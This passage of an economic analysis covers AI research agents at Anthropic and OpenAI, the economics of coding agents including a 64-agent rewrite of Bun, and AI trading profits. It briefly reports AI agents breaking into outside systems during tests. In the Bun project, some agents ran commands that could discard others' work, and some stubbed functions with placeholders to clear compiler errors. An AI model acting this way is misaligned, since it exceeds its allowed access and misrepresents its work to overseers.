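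More chips don't remove the delay when one experiment has to wait for the result of another. A project might need 70 days of thinking and 30 days of experiments that have to run in sequence. Copies that think 50 times as fast would finish the thinking in 1.4 days, so the project would take 31.4 days instead of 100. Neither more copies nor faster thinking would shorten the 30 days of experiments. AI 2027 predicts that from 2028 developers will prefer faster copies to more numerous ones, because the returns to additional copies will be falling.

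Forethought accepts that experiments would slow progress but suggests several ways to limit the delay. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers with time to spare could plan each experiment more carefully and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Training time could fall too. If software became 30 times more efficient, a developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next training run and a factor of 10 to train a better model.

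Small experiments are the weakest of these remedies, because some methods work only at large scale. Forethought notes that past researchers may have found easy improvements each time they got more computing power, and that this source of progress would run out if the number of chips stayed fixed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. That is a tenth of the number *AI 2027* predicts the leading company will run in early 2027, and Anthropic's agents probably run much more slowly than the ones in that forecast.

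Anthropic also rated how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI. At the "collaborates" level, the AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At the next level, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and it either collaborated on or led more than 90%. Claude did not work unsupervised in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

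Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents began working more total hours than its employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed personally were working six times as many hours as the employees, but they spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step. If the same were true of the 30,000, only about 6,000 would be active at any moment. The work of setting up and supervising agents also grew, from 10% of such sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

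OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable figures for mid-August. The company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or about one agent running day and night for each person. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively.

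OpenAI probably spends much less than $7,000 to run the agents. If serving costs were 15% of the price, as they were at Anthropic, $7,000 of tokens would cost about $1,000 to produce. But when chips are scarce, a company that uses tokens for research gives up the full price it could have sold them for, so $7,000 is the better measure of what research copies cost.

OpenAI said in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still decide which questions to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken someone four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) describes the company's next goal, for March 2028, as a system that could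 set its own research questions.

Both companies chose and measured these figures themselves, and most of the figures count activity, not discoveries. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded, and it left out the uncertain cases. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since January 2025, but they also had many more chips. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators see the same kinds of internal data as its employees, which would make such claims easier to check.

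### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that delegating development work to AI was speeding up the company's progress. The evidence at the time was weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

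Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed another staff estimate, made after employees began using the model Claude Mythos. Redwood's best guess was that AI helped about as much as making the staff work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for engineering alone. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise judged in the spring that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

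METR has since found a larger effect. From August to October 2026 it examined Anthropic's training records, computing capacity and results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the company's own tests the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

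METR's measurement of how fast the models improved is the best evidence so far that research copies are worth what they cost to run, because it does not rely on opinions, unlike the informal polls in which some employees claimed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. But METR warned that its tests cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as replying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report from the company.

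Anthropic's agents worked six hours for each human hour, so its researchers had about seven times as many hours of work as they would have had alone, but progress only doubled. Some of those hours may have been spent waiting, and agents are less capable than the people they work with. METR found that agents served mainly as assistants and had not yet made the most important contributions on their own, though it saw signs that this could change soon. The limits that Forethought and Trammell describe would apply mostly after agents begin to make such contributions.

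### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. AI 2027 had estimated their combined share at 11% at the end of 2024, so the leading developers' share has grown quickly. Much of the rest belongs to companies that use it for other purposes. AI 2027 estimated that Google and Meta used only about 30% of their AI chips to develop general AI, and most of the others to recommend content to their users.

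Anthropic's spending on compute is shifting towards research. Serving paying customers took at most 44% of it in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, while training, research and internal use rose from at least 52% to at least 66%. The rest went to free access for users. The customers' share is close to the 28% that AI 2027 expected of the leading company in 2026, and Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, at an annual rate of $46 billion, is slightly above the forecast of $45 billion. But Anthropic is spending only about $18 billion a year on compute, less than half of the $40 billion that AI 2027 forecast.

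Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides how much compute goes to research, because it treats all its compute as one shared pool. It has said that safety received around 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July. AI 2027 had assumed 3%.

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI has since resumed part of this work under tighter controls, but it is unclear whether a wider pause it announced in September has ended.

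When chips are freed from one use, AI developers quickly put them to another. In August, OpenAI moved work on its model Astra to more secure systems, and in the following week the computing capacity used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers gave 17% more capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

Anthropic is planning for far more compute than it has now. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that figure from the company's S-1, while Tom's Hardware adds up the company's contracts to roughly $800 billion. The five largest contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the hardware arrives, nearly six times the current bill. The company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens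 the books*.

The number of copies Anthropic could then keep for research depends on how much it charges for the others. If customers still paid $6.84 for each dollar of compute that served them, Anthropic could cover the cost of all the new hardware by using 15% of it to serve customers, not counting staff, marketing and partners' fees. That would require more than twice today's revenue. If the price fell by three quarters and serving costs did not fall, Anthropic would have to use 58% of the hardware for customers. The share left for research would fall from about two thirds to at most 42%, but that would still be about $43 billion of compute a year, more than three times the amount used for research now.

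## Copies used to write software

AI companies pay for research copies themselves, but coding agents are the first use for which outside customers pay to run many copies at once. Anthropic began selling its coding agent, Claude Code, in mid-2025, and by February 2026 its sales had reached a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A company can add such agents cheaply, but recent studies find that agents can write software much faster than people review the code or customers adopt new software.

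### Why software came first

Programmers can test much of an agent's work automatically. A test is a short program that runs the code and checks the result, so an agent can correct many of its mistakes before anyone reviews the code. Lawyers and managers have no equally quick way to check a contract or a business plan.

The work is also entirely digital, and programmers already had tools for sharing it among many people. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, each contributor works on a separate version and then submits the proposed changes as a pull request, which others can review before merging it into the main version. They can also reverse a change that turns out badly. A company can give agents access to this system without first reorganising its work.

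*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) adds that code has a regular structure and that AI developers had a lot of it to train models on. The paper describes three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub introduced in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents complete tasks alone. A programmer can start several autonomous agents and check their work later, so one person can direct many copies.

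Software engineers' high wages make it easy for an agent to pay for itself. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, an agent that costs $5 only has to save three minutes of the engineer's time.

### What one task costs

In Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison, an agent used $1 to $10 of tokens where an engineer would cost $50 to $100, so the agent was 5 to 100 times cheaper. The comparison covers one model on test tasks that a computer can score, and prices have changed since. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware.

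The comparison also leaves out failed attempts and the time a person spends explaining the task and checking the result. A fuller estimate is

cost of a finished task = (t + h × w) / p

where t is the cost of tokens for one attempt, h the hours of human attention, w the hourly wage and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose an attempt uses $10 of tokens and 15 minutes of a $100-an-hour engineer's time, and half of all attempts succeed. A finished task then costs $70, which is not much less than the $100 it would cost without AI. A tenfold fall in the price of tokens would save $18 of this, while halving the engineer's time would save $25.

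Human attention limits the number of agents too. If an agent needs three hours for a task and a person spends 15 minutes on it, the person can keep 12 agents busy. If the agents were twice as fast, the person could keep only six busy and would finish no more tasks than before.

### How 64 agents rewrote Bun

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used up to 64 agents at once to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how the agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Users download Bun's command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Sumner had written Bun in Zig, which leaves much of the work of managing memory to the programmer, and mistakes in this work kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program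 can run.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and saved the result as a guide for the agents. He then ran about 50 workflows, programs that hand out tasks to agents in a loop. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for errors and a fourth corrected them. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

Within about two minutes of the start of the full run, some agents were using commands that could discard or hide the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. He had also forgotten to pay for faster disk access, so a single slow search could freeze the machine for minutes.

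None of the translated code worked at first. After the agents reorganised it, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some agents replaced functions with empty placeholders instead of fixing them until Sumner changed their instructions. The agents then worked through Bun's tests. In the two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, once every test passed on every platform. The project took 6,778 commits, or saved sets of changes. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz traced only 88 commits to Sumner's own computer.

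The tokens would have cost a customer about $165,000. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read 78 billion, or 113 for every token they wrote, and 92% of what they read came from the cache. If all 64 had worked throughout the 11 days, each would have cost just under $10 an hour and written about 11 tokens per second. That speed is close to the one assumed in the earlier examples, but the cost is only a fifth of the $50 an hour that Epoch AI's revenue calculation seems to require. Fewer agents were probably running for some of that time, which would make the true hourly cost per agent higher.

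Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 2,000 hours each and $50 to $100 an hour, they would have cost $300,000 to $600,000. The agents were therefore two to four times cheaper, before counting Sumner's own time. That is a much smaller saving than in Epoch AI's comparison. The greater benefit was speed, because a year-long rewrite would have held up all other work on Bun.

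Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He also used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. But there is outside evidence that the new version works. Sumner says Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found a matching version number in his installation of Claude Code. By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed, while the new version had corrected 128 old ones.

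The job suited agents unusually well because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the same tests, which made more than a million checks, worked for both. Most software projects have no such specification, so someone has to decide what to build.

Sumner also says he would never have assigned three engineers to this work. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. The project therefore happened only because copies were cheap. If this is common, demand for coding agents could grow well beyond what companies now spend on the same work.

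### Faster writing and slower review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that adopted coding agents throughout its workforce. The study ran from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry.

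In early 2025 the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 × uses AI + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI has written for the developer so far)

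At April 2026 usage, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which means 1.46 times as many pull requests. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected all developers in the same months. The last term grows slowly because each doubling of AI-written lines is associated with only 1.7% more pull requests.

Even the figure of 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two methods that compare users only with colleagues who had not yet started give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically secure, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Earlier studies also disagree. A randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, while Heilman and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers made about 40% more pull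 requests in their weeks of heaviest use.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, it added about 14 pull requests per developer each month, at $61 each. If a developer works 160 hours a month at $50 to $100 an hour, each of the other 30 pull requests cost $260 to $530 in developer time. The tokens were therefore worth their price even if an extra pull request was worth only a quarter as much as an ordinary one, though the $61 excludes other AI tools and the cost of review. At the hourly cost of the agents that rewrote Bun, $856 buys about 88 hours of work a month, so average spending per developer still paid for less than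 one full-time agent.

Review was the main difficulty. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

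The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the company seems to have avoided a sudden fall in quality, though this measure would miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

A company that requires a person to read every change can use only as many coding agents as its reviewers can keep up with. Letting AI review the changes removes this limit and creates work for more copies. In the Bun project, half of the agents assigned to each file were reviewers.

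*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was 8 percentage points lower in a typical quarter. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests a few heavy users cause most of it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%.

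By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company carried the company's label for AI's work. In the 224 organisations, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, but AI use doesn't always leave a trace, so the true share is probably higher. Neither figure measures how much of the work AI did, since a person may have planned these changes in detail or rewritten parts of them.

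### From more code to more software

Demirer and colleagues measured AI's effects beyond the pull request. They combined public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool between 2022 and 2026. They matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers in the same year who appeared not to use AI might have used it privately.

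| Measure | Level after adopting all three generations of tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, which are packaged versions of a program that others can install, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still perform, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

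A simplified version of their model, with a single step and equal weights, shows how tight this limit is:

output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, and code, human effort and output all start at 1. Doubling only the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling human effort as well doubles output. Beyond a certain point, extra copies that only write code are therefore worth almost nothing, while copies that can take over the later steps may still be worth a great deal.

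Customer demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number has grown since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. Many of them may be poor, or people may need time to discover the good ones, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

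App stores are an incomplete test of demand because they don't include software that businesses write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which can still save money. Counting new programs also misses improvements to existing ones, such as the Bun port, which made the program more reliable.

### What the developers earn

Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown quickly by selling to businesses. Anthropic's results come from its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's revenue figure comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which adds that the company declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives both companies' operating losses.

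| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the first row is only a rough comparison. For example, when cloud companies resell Claude, Anthropic records their cut as a marketing expense.

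Annualised revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a year, is less reliable still. In its filing, Anthropic reported about $81 billion for the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). For OpenAI, an earlier figure of $70 billion came down to $50 billion, partly because of accounting (Blake, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue had not grown for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

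How much of this comes from coding is unclear. In February 2026 Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $14 billion. That understates coding's share, because customers also use Claude through other companies' coding tools. Hindustan Times attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude for software and office work. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credited coding and work tools for a 70% rise in annualised revenue in the third quarter and said businesses now provide most of the company's revenue.

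Claude Code's $2.5 billion would have paid for about 29,000 agents running day and night at the hourly cost of the Bun project. At that price, Anthropic's entire $81 billion would pay for only about 950,000, far fewer than the tens of millions that Epoch AI expects the available chips to support. Subscribers often pay less per token than the list price, so the actual number of agents could be several times higher.

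### Whether revenue covers the compute

Anthropic's revenue covers its compute, including what it uses for research. The research firm Sacra reports that in the third quarter the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and brought in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent. That was down from $2.08 in the second quarter, mainly because Anthropic had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. After staff and other costs, it had a small operating loss.

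OpenAI's operating costs were about twice its revenue, so it depends on investors to cover the difference. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock-market listing until 2027. Anthropic needs new money less urgently. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

But Anthropic has committed to spending far more, $900.9 billion in total, nearly all of it on computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year if spread evenly. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, Anthropic would need revenue of about $186 billion a year, 2.3 times its annualised revenue in October. *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company has a similar target for 2028, $190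 to $200 billion.

Coding alone could bring in that much only if about 18 million developers each spent as much on Claude as those in He and colleagues' study did in April 2026. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that the company's revenue base would narrow if business demand for coding levelled off. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may already be close to saturation, which would explain why growth slowed in the third quarter. Spending at He and colleagues' company suggests otherwise, since it rose twentyfold in nine months and was still only 5 to 11% of what the developers would cost at $50 to $100 an hour. Most companies will probably limit such spending more strictly, though, and have less reason to raise it if their reviewers can't keep up.

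## Copies used to trade in financial markets

Trading requires only capital, market data and an account. Unlike selling coding agents, it doesn't depend on customers who can use more code, and a successful trade can pay within days. Karnofsky and Cotra both expected trading to help pay for more copies, but it probably couldn't bring in much. Even the profits of the most successful hedge fund would pay for only about 75,000 agents at the price of those that rewrote Bun.

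### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

A trading firm has already funded a leading AI developer. Liang Wenfeng runs High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021. He started DeepSeek in 2023, and has said that High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek's research.

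*DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that High-Flyer, Liang's firm, managed over 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion) and that its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025. An investment director at another firm estimated that High-Flyer earned more than $700 million as a result, assuming it charged 1% of assets and 20% of gains. DeepSeek reportedly developed its best-known model for less than $6 million, though rivals doubt that figure. How much of High-Flyer's money went to DeepSeek is unknown.

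High-Flyer's returns also owe a lot to a rising market. Chinese quantitative funds that only buy shares gained 35% on average in 2025. One High-Flyer fund had beaten its index by 24 percentage points a year for almost eight years, which is hard to attribute to luck, but it lost 15.7% in a week in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026).

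By then DeepSeek had turned to investors. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in a round that closed in June and was seeking another 50 billion. The first round was about ten times High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025. Liang contributed some 20 billion yuan, part of which may have come from trading. Trading profits therefore paid for DeepSeek's early research but were not enough for its expansion.

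The case also doesn't show that copies of a language model can trade well. According to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), High-Flyer already managed 100 billion yuan in 2021, two years before DeepSeek existed. High-Flyer has since shrunk and stopped taking outside money for its funds. Fund managers often turn money away when they can't invest more of it at the same return.

### How price impact limits profit

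A trader who buys a lot of a share pushes its price up before the order is complete. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) gives the usual formula for the average effect:

price impact = c × σ × (Q / V)^0.5

Here Q is the size of the order, V the day's trading volume, σ the share's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price change) and c a constant near 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes the rule as one of the most robust findings about markets in 30 years, and reports that the exponent stays close to 0.5 across stocks in Tokyo. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites an earlier study of the Madrid and London exchanges that found an exponent of 0.5 on one and 0.7 on the other.

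Suppose a trader expects to gain a on each dollar invested but loses k × Q^0.5 of this to price impact. Total profit is

profit = a × Q − k × Q^1.5

It is largest when

Q = (2a / 3k)^2

At this order size, price impact cancels two thirds of the advantage, and the profit is 4a³ / 27k². Profit falls to zero when the order is 2.25 times as large.

Suppose a share has $1 billion of daily trading and a daily volatility of 2%, and a trader's forecast is worth 0.3% of the amount traded, before costs. If price impact costs σ × (Q / V)^0.5 per dollar, where σ is volatility, Q is the order size and V is the day's volume, the best order is 1% of the day's volume, or $10 million. Price impact costs 0.2% and the trader keeps 0.1%, which is $10,000. If selling the shares later costs as much as buying them, the price impact cost of any given order doubles, so the best order shrinks to $2.5 million and the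 profit falls to $2,500.

A thousand copies that make the same forecast earn $10,000 in total, because the price responds to their combined order. Additional copies raise profit only if they improve the forecast or find something else to trade. Profit grows with the cube of a, so an advantage of 0.6% would earn $80,000. Profits from separate opportunities add up, so trading 1,000 such shares on a new forecast every trading day, at $10,000 per forecast, would earn $2.5 billion a year. This estimate is high, because most shares trade far less than $1 billion a day.

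### Copies that make the same trades

Copies of one model are poor at finding different opportunities. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 copies of the same Qwen model from Alibaba traded real cryptocurrency, each through its own account. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47%, even though users had given their agents different settings and instructions.

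The median account ended with about half its starting value. A 2.3% fee on every trade and the organisers' periodic elimination of the weakest token added to the losses from crowding. Larger accounts probably did better, since users together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited.

Quantitative funds run by people can suffer from a milder form of crowding. After the July 2026 losses, one of High-Flyer's competitors told investors that trading signals that normally offset one another had fallen together. Funds designed to beat China's CSI 500 index did so by only 0.85 percentage points in the first seven months of 2026, compared with an eight-year average of 8.9, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026). Competition may be part of the reason, since the number of Chinese quantitative firms managing over 5 billion yuan grew from 63 to 91 in 2025. But the firm that tracks these funds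 mainly blames a rally in AI shares, which diversified funds could not match.

Competition between developers lowers profit further. If n developers trade on the same forecast and each ignores how its orders reduce the others' profits, they trade more than would maximize their combined profit. In the Cournot model used earlier, their combined profit is 27n² / (2n + 1)³ times what a single trader would earn. Three developers together would earn 71% of the single trader's profit, and ten would earn 29%.

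Trading algorithms may learn to avoid this loss. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated a market of traders that learn by trial and error. Without communicating, the traders learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. Some sustained this by trading aggressively for a while whenever the price suggested that another trader had done so. Others stopped trading aggressively after bad luck with it. But these were simple algorithms in an artificial market, and even perfect collusion would only restore the traders' combined profit to what a single trader would earn.

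### How large trading profits can get

Competition can't remove all the profit from information, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could recover the cost of finding it out, so nobody would try. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for informed traders to recover their research costs. If AI makes research much cheaper, prices don't need to be as wrong, and the remaining profit shrinks with the cost, as in Hanson's argument that owners make copies until the profit is gone.

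The profit from the fastest trading is unusually well measured. When news makes a quoted price out of date, several firms race to trade at that price before the firm that quoted it can cancel. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill counted these races in records from the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts. According to the summary of their results in *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), each FTSE 100 share has about one race a minute, typically lasting 5 to 10 microseconds. Races make up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms account for most of the wins and losses. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) estimates that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

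Language models are far too slow to compete for this prize. At 100 tokens per second, a model needs 10,000 microseconds to write one token, enough time for at least 1,000 races. Extra copies wouldn't help, because only the first order wins. The firms that do compete keep only part of the prize. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that each has to pay for faster equipment to avoid losing to the others, while competition reduces the gains.

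At least one firm has made larger profits from slower trading. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts the average return of Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund at 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. The fund's strategies would have earned less on a larger sum, so Renaissance closed it to outsiders, paid out the profits and kept its size near $10 billion. At 66%, $10 billion earns $6.6 billion a year, which is less than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

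### How well current models trade

The best-known contest, Alpha Arena, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days in October and November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, and the other four with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six lost 30% of their money. GPT-5 came last, losing 59% by ForkLog's figures and over 62% according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

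The rankings have not lasted. Grok and GPT-5 were the bottom two in that contest, but newer versions of both took the top two places in the next one a few weeks later, as ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports. The winner gained 12% on average over two weeks. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models started with $100,000 each and traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks from April 2026. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena. The models, markets and rules differed between contests, but luck probably explains much of the change in rankings.

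*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang 2026) measured how much luck matters by running the same models repeatedly on past markets. In each run, the model started with $100,000 in a simulated account and chose among 56 large US companies once every five trading days. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The table gives each model's average return when the names and dates were hidden.

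| Period | Six language models | S&P 500 fund | Simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026, rising market | −0.6% to +8.1% | +12.1% | +19.0% |
| 2022, falling market | −8.4% to +1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +0.9% to +25.4% | +17.2% | +67.4% |

The models lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they kept about half their money in cash. Wang also calculated each run's alpha, the part of the return left after allowing for movements in the market and in styles such as growth shares. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. A year of trading is too short to detect a small advantage in a single run, but the average over all runs shows none either. The models tended to buy companies with good news, yet in further runs two of them did about as well when given no headlines.

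Some earlier studies reported much better results, partly because their tests used information that was not yet available at the time of the trade. In Wang's data, a simple rule for trading on headlines appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched news to prices by date alone. When the test used only headlines that had already been published, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. Short tests of a few famous shares are also misleading. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two published trading systems over two decades. On randomly chosen large US companies, holding the shares returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for one system and −0.1% for the other.

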